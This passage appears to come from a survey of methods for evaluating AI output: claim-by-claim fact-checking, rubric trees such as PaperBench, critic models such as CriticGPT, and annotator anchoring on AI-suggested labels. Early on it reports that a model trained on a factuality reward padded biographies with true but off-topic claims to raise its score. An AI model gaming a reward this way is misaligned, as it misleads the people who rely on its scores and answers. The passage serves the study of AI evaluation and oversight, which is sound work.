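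Checking each claim separately can miss an error in the answer as a whole, even if every verdict is correct. For example, "A hall that Norden designed collapsed in 1962. She gave up architecture in 1963" could lead readers to think she quit because of the collapse when her reasons were unrelated. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test set of such cases, in which each claim matches the source but the combination gives a false account.

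Faulty splits may have little effect on an average score. *VetScore* (2026), a measure for answers about animal health, had faults in 11 of 120 splits its developers checked by hand. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, but changed the average over all 120 by only 0.006. VetScore also weights claims by risk, as a rubric can for code or proofs, whereas FActScore gives a wrong birthday the same weight as a wrong dose.

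Trivial claims are harder to correct for because a model can learn to produce them. *Core* (2024) warns that a model can raise its precision by stating the obvious or repeating itself. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in training. One method's reward counted supported claims with little regard for relevance, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained true but off-topic claims. The reward rose with the number of such claims.

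### How people and AI judges divide the work now

AI judges now do most claim-by-claim scoring, and people check a sample. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-5 to run VeriScore's pipeline. The human check can be very small. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a model split sentences into claims, and two experts reviewed 20 sentences and the resulting 46 claims before the researchers relied on it.

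Some of these checks are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% of 200 claims and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The researchers concluded that the model performs on par with a person. But differences of at most 4 points on 200 claims could be chance, and agreement with students who disagreed with each other on 27% of the claims is weak evidence that the model's judgments are correct.

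More careful projects have people make the reference labels. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labelled each claim and recorded the passage they relied on. If one found evidence and another found none, the verdict backed by evidence counted. This and similar rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. When another pair relabelled 50 claims, all the labels matched for 94% of them. But that pair received the original passages, so the check covered how people read the evidence, not whether they had found the right evidence.

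Experts also disagree when claims are vague. On the news claims in *NewsBench* (2026), their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy, and experts can reasonably differ on how many statements it takes to prove that. Senior experts decided the final labels. The AI judge was more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one, although about 85% of its rejections were correct or defensible.

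Amatya and colleagues found the same imbalance in VeriScore while testing five published methods for training models to be more factual. None of the methods clearly improved on the original model in a common test, and the details of scoring made more difference than the training. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Two runs of the pipeline on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

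Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many of the wrong rejections probably happened because the search found no support for a true claim, and the pipeline treats unsupported claims as false.

This suggests sending rejected claims to people. The audit covered equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so its figures imply that VeriScore rejects roughly a quarter of true claims and accepts about 4% of false ones. Suppose those rates also held for a more accurate model, with 95 true claims in every 100. VeriScore would reject about 30 of the 100, including 25 true ones, and the model would score 70%. People who rechecked those 30 would find nearly all the false claims and bring the score back to about 95%, with less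 than a third of the work of checking everything. The rates come from small samples and a weaker model, so an evaluator would need to measure them again, including on a random sample of accepted claims.

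## Grading research code and mathematical proofs in parts

In fact-checking pipelines, a model splits an answer into claims, but deciding what to check in a repository of research code or a 20-page proof takes more expertise. To save expert time, experts can write the questions once and an AI judge can answer them for every submission.

### PaperBench's rubric trees

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. An agent receives one of 20 conference papers and has to write code that reproduces the paper's results without using the original code. The evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine and grade it against a rubric, which is a tree of requirements.

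The root of each tree is the replication of the whole paper. It divides into the paper's main contributions, which divide into smaller requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper. Each leaf is pass or fail. Some leaves concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its results match the paper's.

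Each requirement also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to others on the same branch rather than its difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

In the invented example below, the root has two branches. "Method", with a weight of 2, has two leaves, and "Result", with a weight of 1, has one.

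| Leaf | Weight within branch | Share of final score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: the model's code is correct | 3 | 1/2 | Pass |
| Method: the training script ran | 1 | 1/6 | Fail |
| Result: accuracy matches the paper | 1 | 1/3 | Fail |

The method branch scores 3/4, so the submission scores (2 × 3/4 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 50%. The weights also determine how much a grading error changes the score. Wrongly failing the first leaf would lower the score to zero, while wrongly passing the second would raise it to 67%.

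Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it. This took many tens of hours per paper.

### How accurate the AI judge is

The AI judge grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the requirement and the submission's files, or only the most relevant files if they don't all fit. Starace and colleagues tested the judge against their own hand grading of attempts at five papers. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. The judge did best on whether results matched (0.94) and worst on whether code was correct (0.72).

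Grading one submission cost about $66 with o3-mini. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would need 12 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $1,200, about 18 times the cost of o3-mini. They treated the expert grades as perfect, so the test doesn't show how often two experts would agree.

The judge's accuracy in the test was also 83%, but its error rates may not carry over to other submissions. If it wrongly passed 17% of failed leaves everywhere, an agent that achieved nothing would score about 17%, but four of the six agents in the main experiment scored 6% or less. Their scores were this low partly because a submission automatically fails every leaf about running code or matching results if it has no script to run. The judge probably makes most of its mistakes on plausible, partly working code, which better agents produce more often.

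Newer judges come close to human accuracy on single rubric items. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 items from rubrics for research reports and coding agents' work. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4%, and rechecked the rest. This took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. The table gives balanced accuracy.

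| | Best AI judge | Average human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Coding agents | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The comparison favours people, because the final labels came from their own, and any mistake both groups made counts as correct. Both figures are probably higher than an evaluator would see in practice, because Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of items that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

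The judges erred mainly by accepting work that met only part of a requirement or by adding requirements that the item didn't contain. In one example, an agent rightly refuses to reveal a password but tells the user about the confidential rule against revealing it. The item tests whether the agent keeps that rule confidential, but the judge passes the agent for protecting the password.

Three leading models shared 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding. If these figures are the errors that both models in a pair made, divided by all the errors that either made, independent judges with similar accuracy would share about 4% and 7%. A second model would then help, but less than an independent judge.

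Consistent strictness or leniency does not average out, even over hundreds of leaves. For most of the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, at least 97% of the errors on a set of essays were grades that were too low. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier could partly predict an AI judge's verdicts from the rubric's wording alone. This could be because some requirements are harder to meet, but that less easily explains why the judges often failed to change their verdict when the researchers reversed the answer or the requirement.

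Grading several items at once saves money but can be much less accurate. When Peng and colleagues gave judges four or five items about a coding agent in one request, every model they tested lost accuracy, often by more than 10 points. Starace and colleagues merged the lower levels of a rubric tree into larger questions. This cut the cost of grading one submission to a tenth and changed its score only slightly, but it worked badly in some other cases. They expect better judges to need less detailed rubrics, which would take less work to write.

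### Rubrics that models draft

Having a model write the first draft of a rubric is cheaper. But Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could not reliably write a whole rubric, and that checking a complex draft was difficult. Many evaluators now have people revise a model's draft. For *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 drafted a rubric for each research paper and the researchers corrected it. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit presentations, six experts revised model drafts in two rounds, and developing the rubrics still took about 150 hours of human work. People wrote all 2,593 criteria for *ResearchRubrics* (2025), because reviewers who start from a draft may not think beyond it.

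Rubrics drafted by models omit things that experts consider important. Rubrics from *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system for questions about finance, matched 61%, 41% and 81% of experts' criteria on three benchmarks. The lowest figure comes from a benchmark whose experts listed many facts that the questions didn't request, so some of the omissions may be harmless. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing rubrics without examples left out medically important details that human-written rubrics included, and that showing the models rubrics for similar questions helped.

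Unnecessary requirements can do as much damage as missing ones. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had AI judges grade security reports on invented computer systems with known flaws. A report passed only if it met every item in the rubric. With six human-written items, 96–98% of correct reports passed, depending on the format, compared with 4–8% with twelve model-written items. No faulty report passed under either rubric. Most of the harmful model-written items required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing a flaw. In a weighted tree like PaperBench's, such items would lower every score instead of failing good work.

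The same experiment shows why human-written questions are worth having. Without a rubric, one AI judge passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a flaw. With the human-written questions as its rubric, it rejected every report that had missed a flaw and still passed nearly all the correct ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 made a human-written rubric worse when asked to improve it. After four rounds of revision, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. When the model revised its own draft rubric after seeing 36 reports that humans had labelled only "pass" or "fail", the share rose from 6% to more than 80%, and the rubric caught no fewer errors. All the models that wrote, revised and applied these rubrics were versions of Claude, and the reports were synthetic, but unsupervised revision also made rubrics stricter on two datasets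 with human labels.

### Grading proofs and code in the Ramanujan Challenge

A rubric that follows one solution can mark down a valid alternative, which is a particular problem for mathematical proofs. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran from July to August 2026, asked for proofs of two open conjectures and eight results whose proofs were unpublished. One problem was to prove that a certain continued fraction equals 6/(3 − π). Anyone can check this numerically, but a numerical match is not a proof. The organisers received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. Some correct proofs used different main ideas from the official ones.

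Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, divided the grading by type of material rather than by requirement. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Scripts run the code and record whether it works and what it prints. For Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, they also list statements that the code assumes without proof. These records are the "basic grades".
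2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code, using the basic grades. Neither sees the other's material.
3. A third agent compares the summaries and looks for conflicts, such as code that checks a formula only numerically when the proof needs an exact result.
4. A human reviewer or an AI judge grades the proof and the code separately as "correct", "partial" or "major issues".

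To test whether the first three steps help an AI judge, Sorani and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade 137 submissions to the eight questions, with and without the summaries. Because the summaries cost money, both versions of each judge had the same spending limit, 1.25 times the cost of that model's most expensive set of summaries. For example, if that set cost $4, the limit would be $5, so a judge whose summaries cost $3 would have $2 left for its verdict, while a judge without summaries could spend the full $5.

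| | Without pipeline | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Code: agreement with human verdicts | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Code: false positives | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Proofs: agreement with human verdicts | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Proofs: false positives | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Correct proofs marked down | 28.4% | 35.8% |

All three models improved on code, but they started from a poor level. A judge that called all code "partial" would also have agreed with people 54.2% of the time.

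On proofs, the pipeline made the judges stricter but not more accurate overall. The three models gave 411 verdicts, 162 of them on correct proofs. The pipeline reduced the number of incorrect proofs judged correct from 29 to 20, but raised the number of correct proofs marked down from 46 to 58. A verdict of "correct" was right 84% of the time, up from 80%, which is still not reliable enough to accept without a human check.

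The difference between code and proofs may come from the basic grades, which give the judge facts about the code that don't depend on a model's opinion. It may also come from the instructions, because the agent that summarised code was told to say if it found no problem rather than invent one, and the agent that summarised proofs wasn't. Sorani and colleagues didn't test the parts of the pipeline separately, so neither explanation is certain.

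The human verdicts were not independent of the pipeline. Except when judging Lean code, reviewers read AI summaries written by stronger models than the three tested, and they used an AI assistant. Only one person judged each part of a submission. This may have inflated agreement with the pipeline, so the gain on code is less convincing, while the lack of a gain on proofs is more convincing. The study doesn't report how long the reviewers worked, so we can't tell whether the summaries saved them time.

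### What a rubric misses

A rubric can miss a fault that its author didn't anticipate. Asgari and colleagues tested this with 12 reports that each omitted a real security problem outside the planned scenario. The human-written rubric caught none of them. A rubric with a general item about other serious weaknesses caught all 12, but a model revising that rubric often deleted the item as too vague.

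Grading items separately can also miss faults. When PaperBench's judge grades whether a result matches the paper, it sees the output but not the source code. If an agent trained its model on the test data, the result could match for the wrong reason, and the judge could catch the mistake only when grading a separate item on the code. PaperBench's trees list requirements roughly in order of dependence, but they don't specify which ones a result relies on, and the score doesn't account for these dependencies.

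A long rubric is also less informative than its length suggests, because its leaves are correlated. In the longest PaperBench rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves concern whether something ran, so one crash could fail hundreds of them. If the leaves had equal weights and an average correlation of only 0.05, they would be worth about 20 independent leaves by the formula for the effective number of judges. Scores do vary widely between attempts, with one agent scoring 68%, 54% and 14% on the same paper.

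To see which items matter, Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility for each failed report equally among the items that failed it. If three items fail a faulty report, each gets a third of the credit, and if only one item fails a correct report, it gets all the blame. An item that shares all its credit may be unnecessary, but two such items may be the only ones that fail a particular faulty report, so an evaluator should recalculate the shares after deleting each item.

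### When a rubric pays for itself

Writing a rubric moves expert time from grading to preparation. If F is the cost of writing it, h the cost of grading a submission by hand and j the cost of the AI judge, the rubric saves money once the number of submissions exceeds

F / (h − j).

Suppose a PaperBench rubric takes 60 hours to write, which costs $6,000 at $100 an hour, and the AI judge costs $66 per submission. The break-even point depends on how long an expert would otherwise need to grade each submission.

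| Expert time per submission | Cost by hand | Submissions needed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $1,200 | 6 |
| 4 hours | $400 | 18 |
| 1 hour | $100 | 177 |

The 12-hour estimate is for an expert who grades against the full rubric. An expert who gives only an overall verdict might be much faster but would provide less detail. A more expensive judge also delays the savings. With o1 at 830 dollars, savings in the first row would start at 17 submissions instead of 6.

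PaperBench's main experiment produced 18 submissions per paper, from six agents with three attempts each. At 12 hours per submission, grading them by hand would take 216 hours, compared with 60 hours to write the rubric. Grading later agents would add only the cost of running the AI judge, as long as the judge remained accurate on their work.

A model's draft can shorten the time it takes to write a rubric, but checking the rubric may use up the time saved. If a draft halves the writing time to 30 hours, testing it by grading just three submissions by hand would take 36 hours. Rubrics that people write also need testing on submissions, but the results on model-written rubrics suggest that skipping the test is riskier with a model's draft.

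Writing a rubric saves time only if enough submissions fit it. The final analysis included between 11 and 23 submissions for each Ramanujan question, enough to justify a rubric that takes 60 hours to write if grading each submission by hand takes 12 hours. But if several submissions used a different method from the official proof, experts would have to extend the rubric or grade those submissions themselves.

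## Model-written critiques for people who review code

A critique, unlike a rubric, deals with one particular answer and can point to any fault in it. If an AI model writes the critique, a person only has to check the complaint, which is often easier than finding the fault. A critique gives the person more than evidence because it names a supposed fault, but it leaves the verdict open, unlike a suggested label.

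Researchers at OpenAI first tested model-written critiques on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human critiques and showed raters up to eight of its critiques per summary. Raters with this help found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The assisted raters were almost as accurate as the others. The writers judged 71% of their critiques valid, compared with 73% of those written without help.

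### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise ChatGPT's programs. The raters were paid contractors who also labelled ChatGPT's training data. Most of the training followed these steps:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to plant a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing AI critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
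2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The same contractor compares three of these critiques with their own description. They rate whether each one catches the bug, misses other serious problems, or contains invented problems or nitpicks, and how good it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. The critic learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

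Planting the bug makes the comparison easier, because a contractor who reads unaltered code may not know whether it contains a bug, so can't tell whether a critique has missed one. Contractors also agreed with each other less often about critiques of unaltered code. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

### Longer critiques find more bugs and invent more

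A critic that reports more problems is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search called force sampling beam search, which makes the critic quote another passage of the code and comment on it instead of letting it stop on its own.

In the first round, the critic writes four candidate critiques. The search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and has the critic extend each in four ways. After three rounds of extensions there are 28 candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

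reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ sets how much the search favours long critiques. In the invented example below, each quoted passage has one comment.

| Comments | Reward model's score | Total with λ = 0.1 | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

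Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the chosen critique from one with two comments to one with six, without retraining. The standard version of CriticGPT made four comments on average. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would mean training a separate model for each.

### People, the critic, and both together

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Other contractors rated the critiques side by side. They had a description of the known bug but were not told who or what had written each critique.

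CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique both caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries. They also expect some people could outperform the models.

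The results for assisted contractors come from naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught.

| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented problems and nitpicks | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to people alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

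Assisted contractors were therefore better than unassisted ones at covering serious problems, but no better than the critic. This is partly because they often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and more rarely added their own, and deleting comments removes false alarms but doesn't find bugs the critic missed.

The combination did have an advantage over the critic when both bugs caught and false alarms are considered. Suppose a critic catches 65 bugs in 100 programs and raises 45 false alarms. With a lower λ, it raises only 30 false alarms but catches 55 bugs. A person who deletes 15 false alarms and no real bugs from the longer critiques gets 65 bugs with 30 false alarms, which neither setting of the critic can match. McAleese and colleagues found this pattern, but the improvement takes human time, and a developer who cares only about catching bugs would gain nothing from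 it.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, reports that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie, not that assisted people caught 60% more bugs. The 2.4-point difference between the two percentages in the table is small enough to be due to chance.

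### Whether planted bugs represent real ones

The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find. Contractors had chosen them partly because an AI critic sometimes missed them, so the selection doesn't explain why the models beat people. But before McAleese and colleagues added the search, training on planted bugs had led CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them, and it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs.

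The naturally occurring bugs are unrepresentative too, because a person had already noticed each of them. Neither set includes real bugs that every rater missed, though a critic would be most useful for finding those. Both sets also consist of short programs, and most of the complaints concern a single passage, so neither set shows how well a critic would find a bug that depends on several files.

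### More complaints and better verdicts

The one experiment that directly measured verdicts on code, rather than bugs caught, found no clear benefit from critiques. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed the tests, and 20 minutes to pick it without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce solutions hard enough to judge, while the critic wrote a single critique of each.

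They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique and lowered its rating substantially in 24% of these cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same as in the check without critiques. Even then, reviewers would need to reread only that quarter. A critic used this way is also a router, since it selects which answers people reread.

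### How an AI review directs attention

Starting from an AI review can also narrow what people look at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems ranging from poor documentation to logic bugs. They worked without help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that listed every planted problem. This complete review imitated a perfect AI reviewer, and the developers believed an AI had written it.

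The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. They concentrated on the lines the review mentioned, whereas developers without help commented on a wider range of places in the code. ChatGPT's reviews increased the number of minor issues they reported but not the number of serious ones. Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

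Developers given ChatGPT's reviews did not find significantly fewer serious issues. A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), therefore slightly overstates the experiment's results when it describes them as showing that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. The experiment included only 72 reviews, so it could also have missed moderate differences in either direction.

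*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in a much larger setting, where an AI model turned reviewers' comments into suggested corrections to the code. Reviewers who saw the corrections spent 5.5% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the tool's developers collapsed the corrections for reviewers and showed them only to the code's author.

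### Feedback on reviews at a scientific conference

An AI model can avoid some of this anchoring by commenting after the person has made a judgement. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 paper reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet privately sent the reviewer feedback on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The feedback didn't suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore it.

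Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, since it leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all 22,467 selected reviews, which is still 13 points above the control group. An AI model counted 12,222 adopted suggestions. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 in total, which is a little under a dollar per adopted suggestion.

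In blind comparisons of old and new versions of reviews, two researchers preferred the new version in 89 of 100 cases. But those cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their feedback, so the figure doesn't describe the average review. Across all selected reviews, the feedback added an average of only about 14 words.

Clearer reviews don't necessarily mean more accurate judgements. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be chance. Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether decisions improved. Reviewers also rarely received feedback that they had misunderstood a paper, because Thakkar and colleagues required the system to be certain and to quote the relevant passage.

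### OpenAI's later code reviewer

OpenAI made a similar choice when it built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its developers explain that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer, part of OpenAI's coding system Codex, can search the whole repository and run code. It aims for fewer false alarms, even if it misses more bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, showing it to a person is worthwhile when

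p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

is above zero. Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is then worth showing if its chance of being correct is above 23%. A comment on a minor flaw that would save 8 minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right. When the reviewer grades code during a model's training, nobody has to check its comments, so with the same figures the threshold falls to 8%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept more false alarms in training and treat the two uses as separate tasks.

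By the end of 2025, the reviewer was checking every pull request (a proposed change to a shared program) within OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an earlier industrial study of another tool, reports that developers marked 73.8% of that tool's comments as resolved.

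Neither percentage measures accuracy. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, and authors at OpenAI often had Codex make the change. Codex and the reviewer share an underlying model, so the change may not be independent evidence that the reviewer's comment was correct. The percentages also leave out bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes needed fixing later, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures.

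Using one model to write and review code also risks shared errors. In tests on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in code written by people than of those in code written by Codex. Authors also acted on 46% of its comments on Codex's code, compared with 53% for code written by people, though this second gap could have other causes, such as differences in the kinds of changes involved. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about equally effective on both, but warn that teams may start to treat a clean AI review as proof that code is safe.

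### What human reviewers do now

It is clearer that stronger models have changed which questions reviewers answer than that they have reduced the work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among the 322 who were asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees left routine faults to AI review. In effect, they decomposed the judgement, with the AI checking the details and a person checking whether the change solved the right problem.

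This has not clearly saved time overall, because AI also lets developers write more code. Developers who used AI for reviewing had at least as much trouble keeping up with the volume as those who didn't. AI review may still help, since the people with the most code to review may be the most likely to adopt it. The survey also relied on self-reports and had a 9% response rate, so it can't show whether developers now catch more bugs.

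Organisations disagree about how much review people should still do. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code, and Debian, an open-source project whose guidelines require it for every change. The developers they studied preferred a compromise in which programmers fix what an AI reviewer finds before a colleague sees the code. The remaining faults are then mostly ones the AI missed, so showing the colleague the same AI review could draw their attention to the wrong lines.

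## Suggested labels shown to annotators

A suggested label, unlike a critique, gives annotators (raters who label data) a verdict to accept or correct. This should be faster than labeling from scratch if most suggestions are right. The risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring may lead even annotators who read every item carefully to choose different labels than they would have chosen without a suggestion.

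Researchers have tested suggested labels for themes in conversations, errors in translations and the relevance of search results. The time saved and the amount of anchoring varied considerably.

### Themes in conversations

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The main dataset was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes applied to each quote, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

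A control group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as a line of text under the quote, one as the same line with a note that it came from an AI, and one as highlighted answers in the form. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

None of the groups that saw suggestions was faster than the group without them. Annotators spent 54.3 seconds per quote without help, 66.2 with highlighted labels, about 78 with GPT-4's text suggestions and 91.1 with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which could explain much of the 12-second gap for highlighted labels but is less likely to explain the 24- and 37-second gaps for text suggestions.

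The suggestions affected annotators' labels much more than their speed. Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on the format. Annotators were told that the labels came from an AI, but this did not prevent anchoring. Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect, with the majority choosing 65%.

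Such a shift can change what a study concludes. In the control group's labels, 4 quotes mentioned relying on data as a reason for a health decision, compared with 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's text suggestions. A health department that used the assisted labels would think this motive was nearly five times as common as the control group's labels indicate.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the anchoring. Annotators failed 11.6% of the questions that tested whether they understood the task, with no significant difference between groups. Those shown suggestions generally felt more confident. Many of the themes are open to interpretation, so an annotator can find a suggested label reasonable without having thought of it themselves. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts, or people who know the community,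 might be harder to influence than crowdworkers.

### When an AI influences its own answer key

Anchoring is a more serious problem when the same labels are used as an answer key for testing AI models. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when measured against the control group's labels. Both models reached 0.79, with their own labels unchanged, when each was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

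An invented example shows this circularity. Models A and B each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. A agrees with unassisted annotators on 60 questions and B on 70. A new group of annotators then sees A's answers. They would have disagreed with A on 40 questions, but they switch to its answer on 20 of them.

| | Score against unassisted labels | Score against labels made with A's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
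| Model A | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% |

B's score falls because it had matched the original label on 15 of the 20 questions whose labels changed. It loses credit for those 15 and gains credit for the other 5. The weaker model now leads by 20 points.

More generally, if a model agrees with unassisted annotators on a share *a* of items, and annotators give in on a share *c* of the rest, then

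measured agreement = a + (1 − a)c.

In the example, this is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. The formula assumes that suggestions never make annotators less likely to choose the model's answer.

The new score may be right. If the annotators had made 20 careless mistakes and A's suggestions corrected them, 80% would be A's true accuracy. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by having other people judge the changed items without seeing any suggestions.

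Taking suggestions from a different model than the one being tested helps only partly. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, much higher than either model scored against labels from unassisted people. Suggestions that move annotators' labels towards one model's labels are therefore likely to move them towards those of similar models.

Anchoring also weakens the statistical methods that use a small human-labelled sample to correct an AI judge's average. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of a model's answers when only 70% are right. Annotators who don't see the judge's verdicts would catch the 10 in every 100 answers that it wrongly passed, and the correction would lower the score to 70%. If annotators see the verdicts and miss half of those errors, the correction lowers the score only to 75%. The labels in the sample therefore have to come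 from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

### Marking translation errors in advance

Annotators can reject a suggested translation error more easily than a suggested theme because they can check the error against the original text. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced the standard procedure without AI help, in which annotators mark every faulty part of a translation and then score the whole translation.

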